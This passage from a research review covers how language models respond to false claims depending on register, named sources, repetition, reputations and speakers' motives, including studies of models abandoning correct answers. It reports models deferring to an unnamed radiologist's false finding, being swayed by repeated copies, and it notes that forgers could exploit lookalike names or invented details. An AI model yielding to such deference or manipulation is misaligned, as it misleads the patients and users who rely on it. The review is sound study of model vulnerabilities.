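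The plain and authority prompts are worded differently in the published examples, which is another possible reason for the three-point effect of authority. Answering "yes" rejects the claim in the plain prompt, where the question is whether the recommendation contains anything incorrect, but accepts it in the authority prompt, where the question is whether the statement is correct. A model with a slight tendency to say yes would therefore accept more claims with the authority prompt, even if it ignored the clinician. Most of the other arguments lowered acceptance. If they came with the same question as the authority prompt, this tendency would have offset part of the drop, so their real effect may be larger than measured.

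Acceptance rates varied much more between models than between arguments. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, accepted 63.6%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion were usually below 25%. Size wasn't decisive, since the mid-sized gpt-oss-20B did very well. Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones. One of them, MediPhi, had a rate of 0%, but Dennstädt explains in *Medical False Statements* that it refused to answer almost everything.

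Every text in the study contained a false claim, so MediPhi got a perfect score by refusing to answer. GPT-4o's low rate is more credible because it did answer, but we don't know how often it would have rejected a correct recommendation. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

### Why the notes and posts are hard to compare

Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, said in Mount Sinai's announcement that the wording of a claim affects these models more than its correctness does. Showing this would require comparing correct claims with false ones and comparing the same claim in different styles, and the researchers did neither. The Reddit claims had a separate origin from the other set, although Science-Based Medicine describes them as the same false claims in a casual style and Dennstädt writes of "the same or similar" information.

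The difference matters because some false claims are easier to recognise than others. Let $A(r, C)$ be the share of a set of claims $C$ that models accept in register $r$. Let $N$ be the recommendations that physicians invented for the notes, and $M$ the myths from Reddit. The gap in the study is then the sum of two differences:

$$A(\text{note}, N) - A(\text{post}, M) = \big[A(\text{note}, N) - A(\text{post}, N)\big] + \big[A(\text{post}, N) - A(\text{post}, M)\big]$$

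The left side is 46.1 − 8.9, or 37.2 percentage points. The first bracket is the effect of register, and the second is the effect of the different claims. The researchers didn't measure $A(\text{post}, N)$, the acceptance rate for the invented recommendations when they appear as Reddit posts, so we can't split the total into these two effects.

There are good reasons to think the second bracket is large. The invented recommendations include drinking cold milk, avoiding citrus before laboratory tests, and dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. The advice about citrus resembles the real instruction to fast before some blood tests. The Reddit claims include one about rectal garlic and others that equate certain foods with prescription blood thinners. A physician inserting a false line into a note will probably write something easy to miss, while one searching for misinformation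 will pick posts that are recognisably wrong. Popular myths also attract rebuttals, which may be in a model's training data. The invented recommendations were new, so nobody had published rebuttals of them.

The text around the false claim also differs, since an invented recommendation sits in a list of sensible ones, while a post may contain little besides the myth. Length may matter less, because Science-Based Medicine reports that all the prompts were of similar length.

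The vignettes are some evidence that register is not the main cause. They were also clinical texts, yet models rarely accepted their false claims. If clinical language alone made models accept bad advice, the vignettes should have been nearly as persuasive as the notes. However, they may have been less formal than real hospital notes, so register could still explain part of the gap.

### What a matched test needs

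A fair test would present each claim in every register and include both true and false claims. It would keep length and detail the same and vary the named source separately, so that some texts in clinical style are attributed to an anonymous poster. It would also need a control in which the wording changes but the register doesn't, because any rewording can change a model's answer. Someone would have to check that each rewritten text still makes the same claim.

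Some recent designs meet part of this standard. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) combines 12 health claims with four levels of source, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and four levels of evidence, from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) keeps a medical question and a false claim fixed while changing the user's role and the evidence the user offers, among other factors. Both designs separate the speaker from the evidence, but neither varies register by itself.

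Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, did vary the style. They took 3,462 facts, replaced the answer in each with a wrong one, and used templates to express each falsehood in 19 ways. In formal style, for instance, a user might write that the sovereign capital of the French Republic is London. They then asked the model whether Paris was the capital and whether London was. They counted the model as persuaded only if it answered no to Paris and yes to London, and they included only facts that it knew beforehand. The analysis covered 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

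Formal language and appeals to authority both ranked as more persuasive among the 19 forms than chance would predict. But so did the tone people use with small children, which does not sound expert. Commands to remember the falsehood also worked well, as did "Suppose London is the capital of France." A model that answers "London" after that sentence may be reasoning from the supposition, as the user seems to want. The ranking therefore does not separate belief from playing along, nor does it show how much more persuasive one form was than another. Larger Llama and Gemma models were harder to persuade overall than smaller ones, but the Qwen models trained to follow instructions were easy to persuade at every size.

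In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model write up each false claim as passages of about 500 words in six styles: encyclopedia entry, news report, scientific reference, blog, technical language and confident language. They then tested models on questions the models had answered correctly without a passage. When one fact was enough to answer the question, the encyclopedia and scientific styles misled models more. When the answer required combining several facts, news reports and confident language misled them more.

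So no style was the most persuasive in general. Peng and colleagues also rescaled these results to make the differences between styles easier to see, which hides how big the differences were. They may have been modest. In a related test of single-fact questions, every model kept its own correct answer less than 20% of the time after reading one false passage, which left little room for a persuasive style to lower that rate further.

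### True stories in the wrong genre

A text's style can also lead a model to reject true claims. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked four models to label news articles as real or fake. All the articles in the main comparison were real and came from one collection. GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of the entertainment articles fake, compared with 12.1% of the hard news (subjects such as politics and crime). DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of the entertainment articles and 7.4% of the hard news fake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely called real articles fake and showed no clear difference between the genres.

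This comparison has the same weakness as the one between discharge notes and Reddit posts, since the two groups of articles report different events. Lai therefore had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the entertainment articles in the style of hard news while keeping their main claims. If style had caused the distrust, the models should have called fewer of the articles fake after the rewrite. But DeepSeek called 5 fake before the rewrite and 5 after, and GPT-5.2 called 11 fake before and 16 after.

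The increase for GPT-5.2 may be due to chance. The model stopped calling two articles fake and started calling seven others fake, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time if rewriting had no effect. Labels can also change when the same prompt is rerun. When Lai reran the original prompt on 249 real articles that DeepSeek had called fake, DeepSeek changed its answer on 94. A sample of 50 is too small to rule out a modest effect of style in either direction, but it gives no sign that a sober style would close the gap.

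The models' stated reasons suggest that subject matters more than style. Lai examined 85 of the errors by DeepSeek and GPT-5.2. In about a third, the model treated claims about somebody's private life as impossible to verify, and in about a quarter it dismissed entertainment journalism as a whole. Rewriting a story about a celebrity's divorce in a sober style doesn't change its subject.

### A radiologist's sentence and a tool's output

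Among tests that keep the claim fixed, the largest effect comes from a small pilot study by Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*. They asked four Claude models yes-or-no questions about medical images and recorded the answers. Then they introduced a false finding that contradicted the correct answer. In one condition, the finding came from an image-analysis tool that the model could call, and was in a format meant for software. In the other, it was a quoted sentence from an unnamed radiologist, added to the conversation. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer.

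| Model | False finding from the tool | False finding from the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Roy and colleagues had predicted no difference, because an earlier experiment found that wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. The difference they found is too large to dismiss despite the small numbers, but it has several possible causes. The models may give more weight to radiologists than to software, or to ordinary sentences than to tool output. They may also have treated the quoted sentence as the user's own opinion and agreed out of deference. A model also received the tool's finding only if it called the tool. Sonnet 5 didn't call it in 7 of its 15 cases, and those 7 counted as successes.

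In 16 of 18 cases, Opus 5 gave the same answer whether the tool returned the correct finding or the false one, so its near-perfect record with the tool is also less impressive than it looks. It seems to have mostly ignored the tool, which protects a model from false findings but also deprives it of true ones. Roy and colleagues propose a simple follow-up in which the radiologist's finding arrives through the tool and the software's finding arrives as a sentence. This would separate the effect of the source from the effect of the format.

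### The older finding that models ignore style

The best-known experiment on this question, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), suggested that models paid too little attention to signs of careful writing. It tested five models from 2023: GPT-4, Claude Instant, LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna and WizardLM. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether antidepressants work better than a placebo, then searched Google for pages on both sides and extracted the most relevant passage from each. After filtering, the set for LLaMA-2 had 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

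The model read two passages with opposite answers and had to reply "yes" or "no". A passage's *win rate* was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer. Each passage in the analysis appeared with at least five opposing passages, in both orders, because models can favour a passage for its position.

Wan and colleagues first looked for features that went with a high win rate. Readability and variety of vocabulary didn't matter. Low perplexity and positive sentiment each had at most a small effect. The best predictor was how closely the passage matched the question, as measured by a program that compares meanings, though this didn't hold for GPT-4.

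Wan and colleagues then edited the passages that supported "yes" and measured the change in win rate. As a control, they added only "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or making the text more technical, objective or confident had no effect or made the passage less convincing. Adding an opening sentence that stated which question the text was about made it substantially more convincing. They concluded that models relied too much on relevance and largely ignored features that people consider important for credibility.

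Some of the edits changed content as well as style. In one example, the original passage says that a landline is probably more secure than a cell phone and urges readers to use it to verify strange requests. The "objective" version says that landlines may be more secure and leaves out the advice. A model could reasonably treat this version as weaker support for the passage's side. Among the edits meant to increase relevance, one added a sentence that stated the answer outright. The line naming the question is better evidence, because it added no information about the answer.

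The instructions also told the models to use only the information in the passages, so they weren't supposed to check a claim against their own knowledge. *MillStone* (2025), a benchmark of how open-minded models are, objects that the prompts in this experiment may strongly bias the response. Under such an instruction, a passage that plainly addresses the question has an advantage it might not have in ordinary use.

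Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate a passage's credibility from one to five, and the ratings had little to do with which passages their answers agreed with. Asking models only for their opinion of a text would therefore have missed most of what influenced their answers.

### How the results fit together

The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Omar and colleagues found a large difference between hospital notes and Reddit posts but didn't use the same claims in both. Lai and Wan and colleagues changed mainly the style and found little benefit from sounding serious. Du and colleagues did find an advantage for formal language, but its size is unknown, and they tested much smaller models than the best current ones.

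The experiments differ in whether anything in the context opposes the false claim. Nothing in the discharge note contradicted the line about milk, so the model had to use its own knowledge to object. In the tests that compared web passages, the context always included an opposing answer. Peng and colleagues found that models kept to what they knew much more often when a correct passage accompanied the false one. A persuasive style may therefore matter most when the context contains only one text on the subject. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pradhan and Goley's analyst had great influence despite three dissenting sources.

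The yes-or-no format that Wan and colleagues used could also have hidden a small effect of style. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, and scientific references raise it to 70%. If the model has to choose one word, it will choose "yes" in both cases, and the references will seem to have no effect. A numerical estimate, like the one Pradhan and Goley asked for, can show this shift. But the format probably didn't hide a large effect, because Wan and colleagues averaged over many contests. Some of these were presumably close, and a strong preference for references would have changed their outcomes.

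The most convincing explanation is that "style" meant different additions in different experiments. The technical edits to the web passages were mostly ornament, because the editing model was told not to change the content. In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, a concrete description of the data increased the analyst's influence much more than ill-fitting jargon did. Such a description, if true, is a reason to believe the estimate, while the jargon is closer to ornament. On this reading, both older and newer models respond weakly to expert tone alone and more strongly to details that would count as evidence if somebody had checked them. A forger can therefore gain much more by inventing a sample size than by adding technical words to a bad argument.

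The effect of model age is harder to assess because these experiments used different tasks as well as different models. In Roy and colleagues' pilot, the newer Claude models were much less likely than Haiku 4.5 to follow a false finding from the tool, but they followed the radiologist's sentence almost as often. This suggests that newer models aren't more careful about every kind of text. Running Wan and colleagues' edits on current models would show whether references still have little effect. The discharge-note experiment still lacks a measurement of $A(\text{post}, N)$, which would need only the invented recommendations rewritten as Reddit posts.

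## How models weigh names, reputations and motives

The advice to drink cold milk could come from a hospital, an anonymous forum user or a company that sells milk. A vigilant reader would consider what kind of source it is, how reliable it has been and what it stands to gain. Models respond clearly to the kind of source and to well-known names. They respond much less to differences in reliability between news sites, and their attention to motives seems to depend on how plainly the text presents those motives.

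In most of these experiments, the model's only evidence about the source is a name or description supplied by the experimenter. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a study of how AI agents respond to pressure from users, points out that a speaker can make such claims without effort or risk, so they are weak evidence when the speaker and listener may want different things. Anyone can type the name of a health ministry above a table. The safety of a model that trusts ministries more than strangers therefore depends on how well the system around it checks where the text came from.

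### Official sources and private individuals

Schuster and colleagues built their test from invented facts about invented people, buildings and companies, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. For each fact they made equally plausible alternatives, such as a different nationality or date of birth, which gave 7,440 conflicting pairs. The models saw both versions as tables and had to choose between them. The sources, also invented, included a town's civil registry, local newspapers, people with common names such as Natalie Kennedy, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505.

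A model may favour one answer for reasons that have nothing to do with the source, so the researchers measured how much its answer changed when they added the names. Let $P(A)$ be the probability that the model chooses table A when neither table has a source, and $P(A \mid x, y)$ the probability when table A comes from source $x$ and table B from source $y$. The source preference is

$$SP = P(A \mid x, y) - P(A)$$

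If a model chooses table A with 55% probability when no sources are given, and with 70% probability when A comes from the registry and B from a social media user, its preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over all the pairs and showed the tables in both orders.

All 13 models favoured a table with any kind of source over one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals last, whether named people or social media users. Eleven put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

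This ranking is sensible for many of the facts in the test, since a civil registry should have more reliable records of people's dates of birth than a stranger does. The models' choices about whether to answer were less sensible. In another version of the test, they could reply that the question couldn't be answered. Eight of the 13 gave that reply a probability below 10%, even when neither table had a source and nothing favoured one over the other.

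The source a model says it finds more credible does not reliably predict its choices. The researchers asked each of the 13 models about 15 contrasts between sources. In 38 of the 195 cases, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had shown when choosing between tables.

### Two copies against one registry

The researchers then let social media users, the least trusted sources, outnumber a government agency, the most trusted, in three ways: two users each posted the same table, one table carried both users' names, or one user's table appeared twice. A second user adds another source, whether the two post separate tables or share one, but repeating one user's table doesn't.

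The models' preference between sources depended on the number of copies of a table and hardly at all on the number of people it came from. Compared with a single post, two tables from different users changed the preference by 34 points on average, two copies from the same user changed it by 30, and one table with both users' names changed it by only 6. All 13 models preferred social media to the government agency when the table appeared twice, but they preferred the agency when one table carried both names.

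An instruction that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" reduced the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned one of their smallest models, Gemma-3-4B. They kept an unchanged copy of it as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to give the same answers whether or not a table was repeated. If $U$ is a prompt with each table shown once and $R$ is the same prompt with one table repeated, the training minimised

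$$0.2\, D\big(\text{teacher}(U), \text{student}(U)\big) + 0.8\, D\big(\text{teacher}(U), \text{student}(R)\big)$$

where $D$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The first term keeps the student's original preferences, and the second makes it answer the repeated version as if it had seen each table once.

The training sources were newspapers and named people, while the test sources were government agencies and social media users, so the student model had to apply what it learned to new kinds of source. When a government table competed with an unattributed one, adding a prompt to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table, a drop from 29.6 points to 21.5. When the competing table came from a social media user,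 the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

This is a large improvement, but it comes from one small model and reflects the training and the prompt together. That model originally favored the government over social media by only 3.4 points, so there was little source preference to preserve. The gap rose to 9.1 points after training.

The method may also teach a model to ignore real corroboration. When two users were named above one table, the untrained models gave the second user very little weight. After training, the model responded to two users with separate tables more like it responded to two users named above one table. The tables didn't show where each source got its information, which a model would need to know to tell copies from independent reports.

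### Familiar names in news and shopping

Tests with invented names show how a model treats a kind of source, while tests with real names also reflect what the model learned about those names in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories, research papers or product offers with equivalent content but different sources. Most of the larger models strongly preferred some sources over others, and their preferences were similar.

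Khan and colleagues also used 3,855 sets of real articles from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. When they swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles, the models' choices changed noticeably. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

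A model can also fail to recognise a name in another form. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it was given the full name, but in only 53% when it was given the organisation's X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that a forger could exploit this by making up names that resemble trusted ones.

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied newer models in live web searches for products, hotels and research papers. Even when items met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the results, all 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others. Ten favoured Booking.com, for example, and six avoided Expedia.

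They then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the models typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, they chose it 2% of the time. When the models had no clear preference about either site, they chose it 19% of the time.

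The names probably account for only part of this gap. Song and colleagues classified sites as favoured or avoided using the same searches in which they counted the bad choices, so anything else that made a site's listings attractive, such as clearer descriptions, would also raise the 68%. Hiding the site names and addresses shrank both the average advantage of favoured sites and the average disadvantage of avoided sites by about 6 points. With names visible, the most common favoured sites had typically scored 15 points above average, and the most common avoided sites 18 below. These figures cover different sets of sites, but they suggest that much of the preference came from the listings themselves.

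A better test of the names swapped them between two listings and changed nothing else. Models chose a product 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it was listed under the name of a favoured site rather than an avoided one. The difference was 3 to 24 points for hotels and 9 to 21 for research papers.

One reason is that models use the name to fill in missing information. When a user asked for a product below a certain price and the listing gave no price, some models reasoned that a favoured shop usually has low prices. When both listings showed the same price, within the user's limit, all five models tested became less likely to choose the favoured shop, by 3 to 28 points. A shopper without a price might reasonably make the same guess, but a model could also tell the user that the price is missing.

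Song and colleagues also trained models to prefer invented sources. They used preference training to teach three small models to choose the better of two products, and labelled the products with made-up shops such as Kelto and Varnis. In one version, Kelto had the better product in 80% of the training pairs. When the models later compared equally good products, they chose the shop that had usually had the better product in training 70% to 75% of the time. If the shop had had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time, and after evenly balanced training they chose it about half the time. This resembles Unkelbach's account of fluency, in which people rely on a sign because it was informative in the past. The models learned to rely on the shop's name even though the training rewarded them only for choosing the better product.

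Models that read images have also learned the reputations of news outlets. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed such models screenshots of the same articles under eight mastheads, from the *New York Times* to the *National Enquirer*. In the model they studied most closely, the credibility scores correlated at 0.88 with professional ratings of the outlets. Because the study used only eight outlets, the true correlation could be far lower.

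Liao and Cao also report that the outlet's name outweighed the quality of the article's sourcing by about 1.8 to 1, but neither a named author nor the page layout did. They interpret this as deference to a name over the evidence. But they asked the models whether the screenshot showed "a credible, trustworthy news source", and the masthead is the best evidence on that question, since a good newspaper can publish a badly sourced article. The result shows that the models have learned something about reputations, but not that they would believe the article.

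### Reliable and unreliable news sites

Ashkinaze and colleagues measured whether a source's reputation affects how far a model changes its answer. They chose 132 news sites, half with high reliability scores and half with low ones, and spread each half evenly over three levels of popularity. The reliability scores combine ratings from several organisations. The questions had numerical answers and covered trivia, American opinion surveys, World Bank statistics and real search queries. Each claim was either the true answer or the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, two or three.

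Suppose the question is how many countries there are in Africa. The true answer $T$ is 54, and the model's first answer $P_1$ is 50. The next message says that a named news site gave the answer as 108, which is the claim $C$, and asks what the model thinks now. If it answers 60, that is $P_2$. Two quantities describe the trial:

$$\text{update} = |P_1 - P_2| = |50 - 60| = 10$$

$$\text{improvement} = |P_1 - T| - |C - T| = 4 - 54 = -50$$

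The improvement is negative because the claim is further from the truth than the model's first answer. *Source discernment* is the correlation, across many trials, between the size of the update and the reliability of the site. *Truth discernment* is the correlation between the size of the update and the improvement. Both are rank correlations and range from −1 to 1. In this example, a model with good truth discernment would have stayed close to 50.

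The researchers ran about 670,000 trials with 13 models, with GPT-5 among the newest. The table gives results for six of them. The last column shows how often a model kept a correct answer when the site gave a wrong one.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
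| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |

Source discernment was between 0.02 and 0.06 in all 13 models, so the reliability of the site had almost no effect on how far they moved. The site's popularity had a slightly larger effect, with an overall correlation of 0.07 compared with 0.03 for reliability. Larger and newer models generally had better truth discernment, but not consistently better source discernment. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model judge whether a number fits what it knows, but that judging a site requires specific knowledge that training may not provide.

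The size of an update is a crude measure of trust because a change of 10 is large for the number of countries in Africa but negligible for a country's population. Pooling such questions can hide a real effect of the source, so the researchers also compared updates only where the question and the size of the error were the same. The models updated more for the more reliable site in 51% to 52% of these comparisons, with ties counted as half, so any effect of reliability was small.

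The crude measure causes more trouble for truth discernment. A model that starts at 50 and always moves halfway toward whatever it reads would move 2 toward the true answer of 54 and 29 toward the false answer of 108. It gives both claims equal weight, but its score falls because it moves further toward the false one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may therefore have scored −0.25 because it moved readily toward any claim, not because it favoured false ones. This would fit with its abandoning almost half of its correct answers. GPT-5's 0.22 may also understate how selective it was, if its first answers were usually close to the truth.

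In another condition, the prompt asked the models to rate the site's reliability before answering again. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the professional scores, so the models had some information about the sites' reliability. But source discernment rose only to 0.09. It was 0.46 when the researchers calculated it with the models' own ratings instead of the professional ones. The researchers conclude that models misjudge some sites and don't make full use of the judgments they have. The 0.46 may be inflated, because the models had already read the claim when they rated the site. A ridiculous number in the claim could have lowered both the site's rating and the size of the update.

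### Whether a good name should count for this claim

A news site's overall rating is weak evidence that it has the right figure for Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984, so a model that ignores the rating may be doing nothing wrong. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that a source's credibility can depend on the claim. Their example is Drugs.com, which is more credible about drugs than about films. They say nobody has ratings for each combination of source and claim on the scale they needed, so they limited the problem by using news sites, which cover many subjects.

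That is a good reason for the design, but it doesn't establish how high source discernment should have been. The ideal is above zero, since a careful newsroom presumably checks its numbers more often than a careless one, but it may not be far above when the model already has a good idea of the answer and the claim is three times too high. A score of 0.03 is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than it would be if the sites were reporting on recent events. But the objection doesn't explain why popularity mattered more than reliability, unless popular sites also report numbers more accurately.

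Another possible explanation for the low source discernment is that the user could have misquoted the site. The researchers tested this by telling GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that they had found the site's answer in their own web search, but their discernment stayed close to zero.

Models can adjust their trust in a source depending on the subject when the match between the two is obvious. Khan and colleagues asked models to recommend papers for a seminar. The models chose papers labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health and 19% of the time when it was computer vision, so they weren't simply following the journal's prestige.

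Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, found that this matching can depend on vocabulary alone. Guan gave six models vague New-Age statements and attributed each to a scientist or a spiritual leader. In an earlier study, people had found such statements more credible from the scientist, rating them 4.34 out of 7, compared with 3.69 from the spiritual leader. Guan tested each model with two kinds of prompt, and the spiritual leader was rated higher in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Guan then wrote equally meaningless statements in the vocabulary of physics, and the models rated the scientist higher in 10 of 12. Since both sets of statements were empty, the models were judging whether the speaker suited the vocabulary. Guan used only two statements of each kind.

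In another of Guan's experiments, the models could see each source's record. Two people in a fictional village forecast the level of a river for 20 weeks, and one was right 18 times and the other 10. Each then endorsed explanations of other events, such as a recurring fever that might come from conditions in the goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. Five of the six models rated a natural explanation 18 to 30 points more credible, on a scale of 100, when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the other did. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points.

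The models already rated the spiritual explanations close to zero, so a bad endorsement could barely lower them. Guan therefore asked the models to answer as residents of a village where people believe spirits exist. The gap between natural and spiritual explanations remained in four of the five models and disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B.

Guan interprets this as models limiting how widely they apply a forecaster's record, but some models barely did so for natural explanations. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave the record as much weight when judging natural causes, such as the goat pens, as when judging the next river forecast. Skill at predicting a river is some evidence of general good sense, but it should count for less when the subject is disease. The same mistake would lead a model to trust a hospital's billing department on medical questions.

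### What the speaker stands to gain

A source can know the truth and still have a reason to say something else. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of vigilance in AI agents, cites evidence that people find scientific research less credible once they learn it was privately funded. In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, hints about an analyst's conflict of interest had almost no effect on models, but the hints were hard to interpret. Wu, Liu and colleagues made the motives much clearer in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (2025).

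The first experiment was a game in which two players estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in an image. Before giving a final answer, the second player sees a number from the first player, which is either deliberate advice or the first player's actual answer, seen in secret. The secretly seen answer deserves more trust because advice can be misleading, especially when the players are competing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing as the second player, moved further toward the secretly seen answer than toward advice. They also moved further toward the first player's number when the players shared the reward than when the players competed for it.

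The next experiment compared models with a mathematical standard for taking advice from interested parties. It assumes that a speaker cares partly about the listener and partly about personal gain. If $R_L$ is what the listener gets from following the advice, $R_S$ is what the speaker gets, and $\lambda$ is the speaker's benevolence on a scale from 0 to 1, the speaker is more likely to give advice with a higher value of

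$$R = \lambda R_L + (1-\lambda) R_S$$

The listener infers how good an option is from the speaker's recommendation by estimating how likely this speaker would be to recommend a good option and how likely to recommend a bad one. The closer these probabilities are, the less the listener can learn from the recommendation.

This simplified example uses made-up numbers. An option is equally likely to be good for the listener ($R_L = 1$) or bad ($R_L = -1$), and the speaker recommends it with probability $1/(1+e^{-2R})$. A friend has a benevolence of 0.8 and a stranger 0.2. Either may receive a commission worth 3 if the listener accepts. A rational listener who hears the recommendation should give these probabilities that the option is good.

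| Speaker | No commission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 83% | 70% |
| Stranger | 60% | 50% |

The stranger with a commission would recommend the option almost regardless of its quality, so the listener learns nothing and stays at 50%. The friend's advice is still informative, because the friend would be fairly reluctant to recommend a bad option even for money.

Wu and colleagues described 16 speakers, one for each combination of four degrees of closeness to the listener and four possible rewards for making the recommendation. The recommendations concerned finance, real estate and medicine. Each model rated how much it trusted each speaker, how attractive each reward was to the speaker, and how good it thought the recommended option was. The researchers fitted the mathematical standard to the first two ratings and compared its predictions with the third.

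The correlation between predictions and ratings was between 0.79 and 0.91 for the four leading models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was about 0.7 for the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, and between 0.29 and 0.61 for three small models. A high correlation means that a model's ratings were consistent with each other. A model could have a high correlation even if it trusted the wrong people, as long as it gave their recommendations more weight.

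The correlations were far lower for real advertising. Wu and colleagues removed the brand names from transcripts of 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B for the same three ratings. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. They conclude that the models' vigilance weakens in realistic settings, partly because other details distract them. As support, they report that the standard fitted the shortest transcripts better than the longest. But 6 of the 24 correlations in that comparison are zero to at least 14 decimal places, probably because of a problem with the fitting.

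Differences between the two experiments could also explain much of the drop. In the experiment with 16 speakers, the model rated all of them in one conversation, where only the speaker and the reward changed. The advertisements were in separate conversations and promoted different products, and every channel had a sponsor. If the motives hardly vary, even a perfectly vigilant reader's ratings will depend mainly on how the products differ. The low correlations therefore don't show that the models believed the advertising. To test that, an experimenter could present the same transcript as a paid promotion and as an unpaid review, then compare the ratings.

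When Wu and colleagues asked the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product, all 12 correlations rose, 8 of them significantly, though the highest was still only 0.31. The transcripts stayed the same, so the models may already have been able to give motives more weight. But they added the request to all three questions, including those about trust and rewards, and this alone could have made the answers more consistent.

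A model's role can also affect how it weighs a speaker's motives. In the experiment with 16 speakers, DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when the model itself received the recommendation and −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it. For o1 and o3-mini, the drop was about 0.1. A chatbot is usually in the helper's position, for instance when a patient asks whether to follow a dairy company's advice about milk.

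## Why a model may notice a flaw and go along with it

A model can detect a problem with a claim without the problem affecting its answer. Pradhan and Goley found models that questioned an analyst's statistics and then endorsed the analyst, and Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models made only partial use of their own ratings of news sites. Researchers therefore have to measure recognition (whether a model can identify a sign of reliability when asked) separately from influence (whether that sign changes its answer). In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) measured both in 13 models. Most of the models could identify which of two sources had the better record, but the record's effect on their choices ranged from none to determining them entirely.

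### Swapping two track records

One of the 500 scenarios concerns a reference binder that is in either the upper or the lower cabinet. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00. Two observers later disagree. Suppose the first says it is in the upper and the second says the lower. The text also lists eight earlier reports by each observer that someone has since checked. The first observer was right seven times and the second four times. The model has to choose which location the evidence supports better.

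The researchers then exchange the two histories and change nothing else, so that the observer who says "lower" is now the one with seven correct reports. The effect of the swap is

$$P(\text{lower} \mid \text{second observer better}) - P(\text{lower} \mid \text{first observer better})$$

where each probability is a share of scenarios. If a model chose the second observer's location in 80% of scenarios when that observer had the better record and in 30% when the other did, the effect would be 50 percentage points. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model which observer had been right more often.

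The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column, from a related test, shows how much the model's choice changed when two reports were based on separate observations instead of the same one.

| Model | Named the better source | Effect of swapping records | Effect of separate observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
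| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

GPT-6 Sol changed its choice in every scenario and Qwen3.8-27B in none. GPT-5.4 hardly used the records, but its choices depended strongly on whether the reports were independent, so it didn't ignore all evidence. When the researchers added a trusted record of the binder's final location, all six models chose correctly at least 96% of the time.

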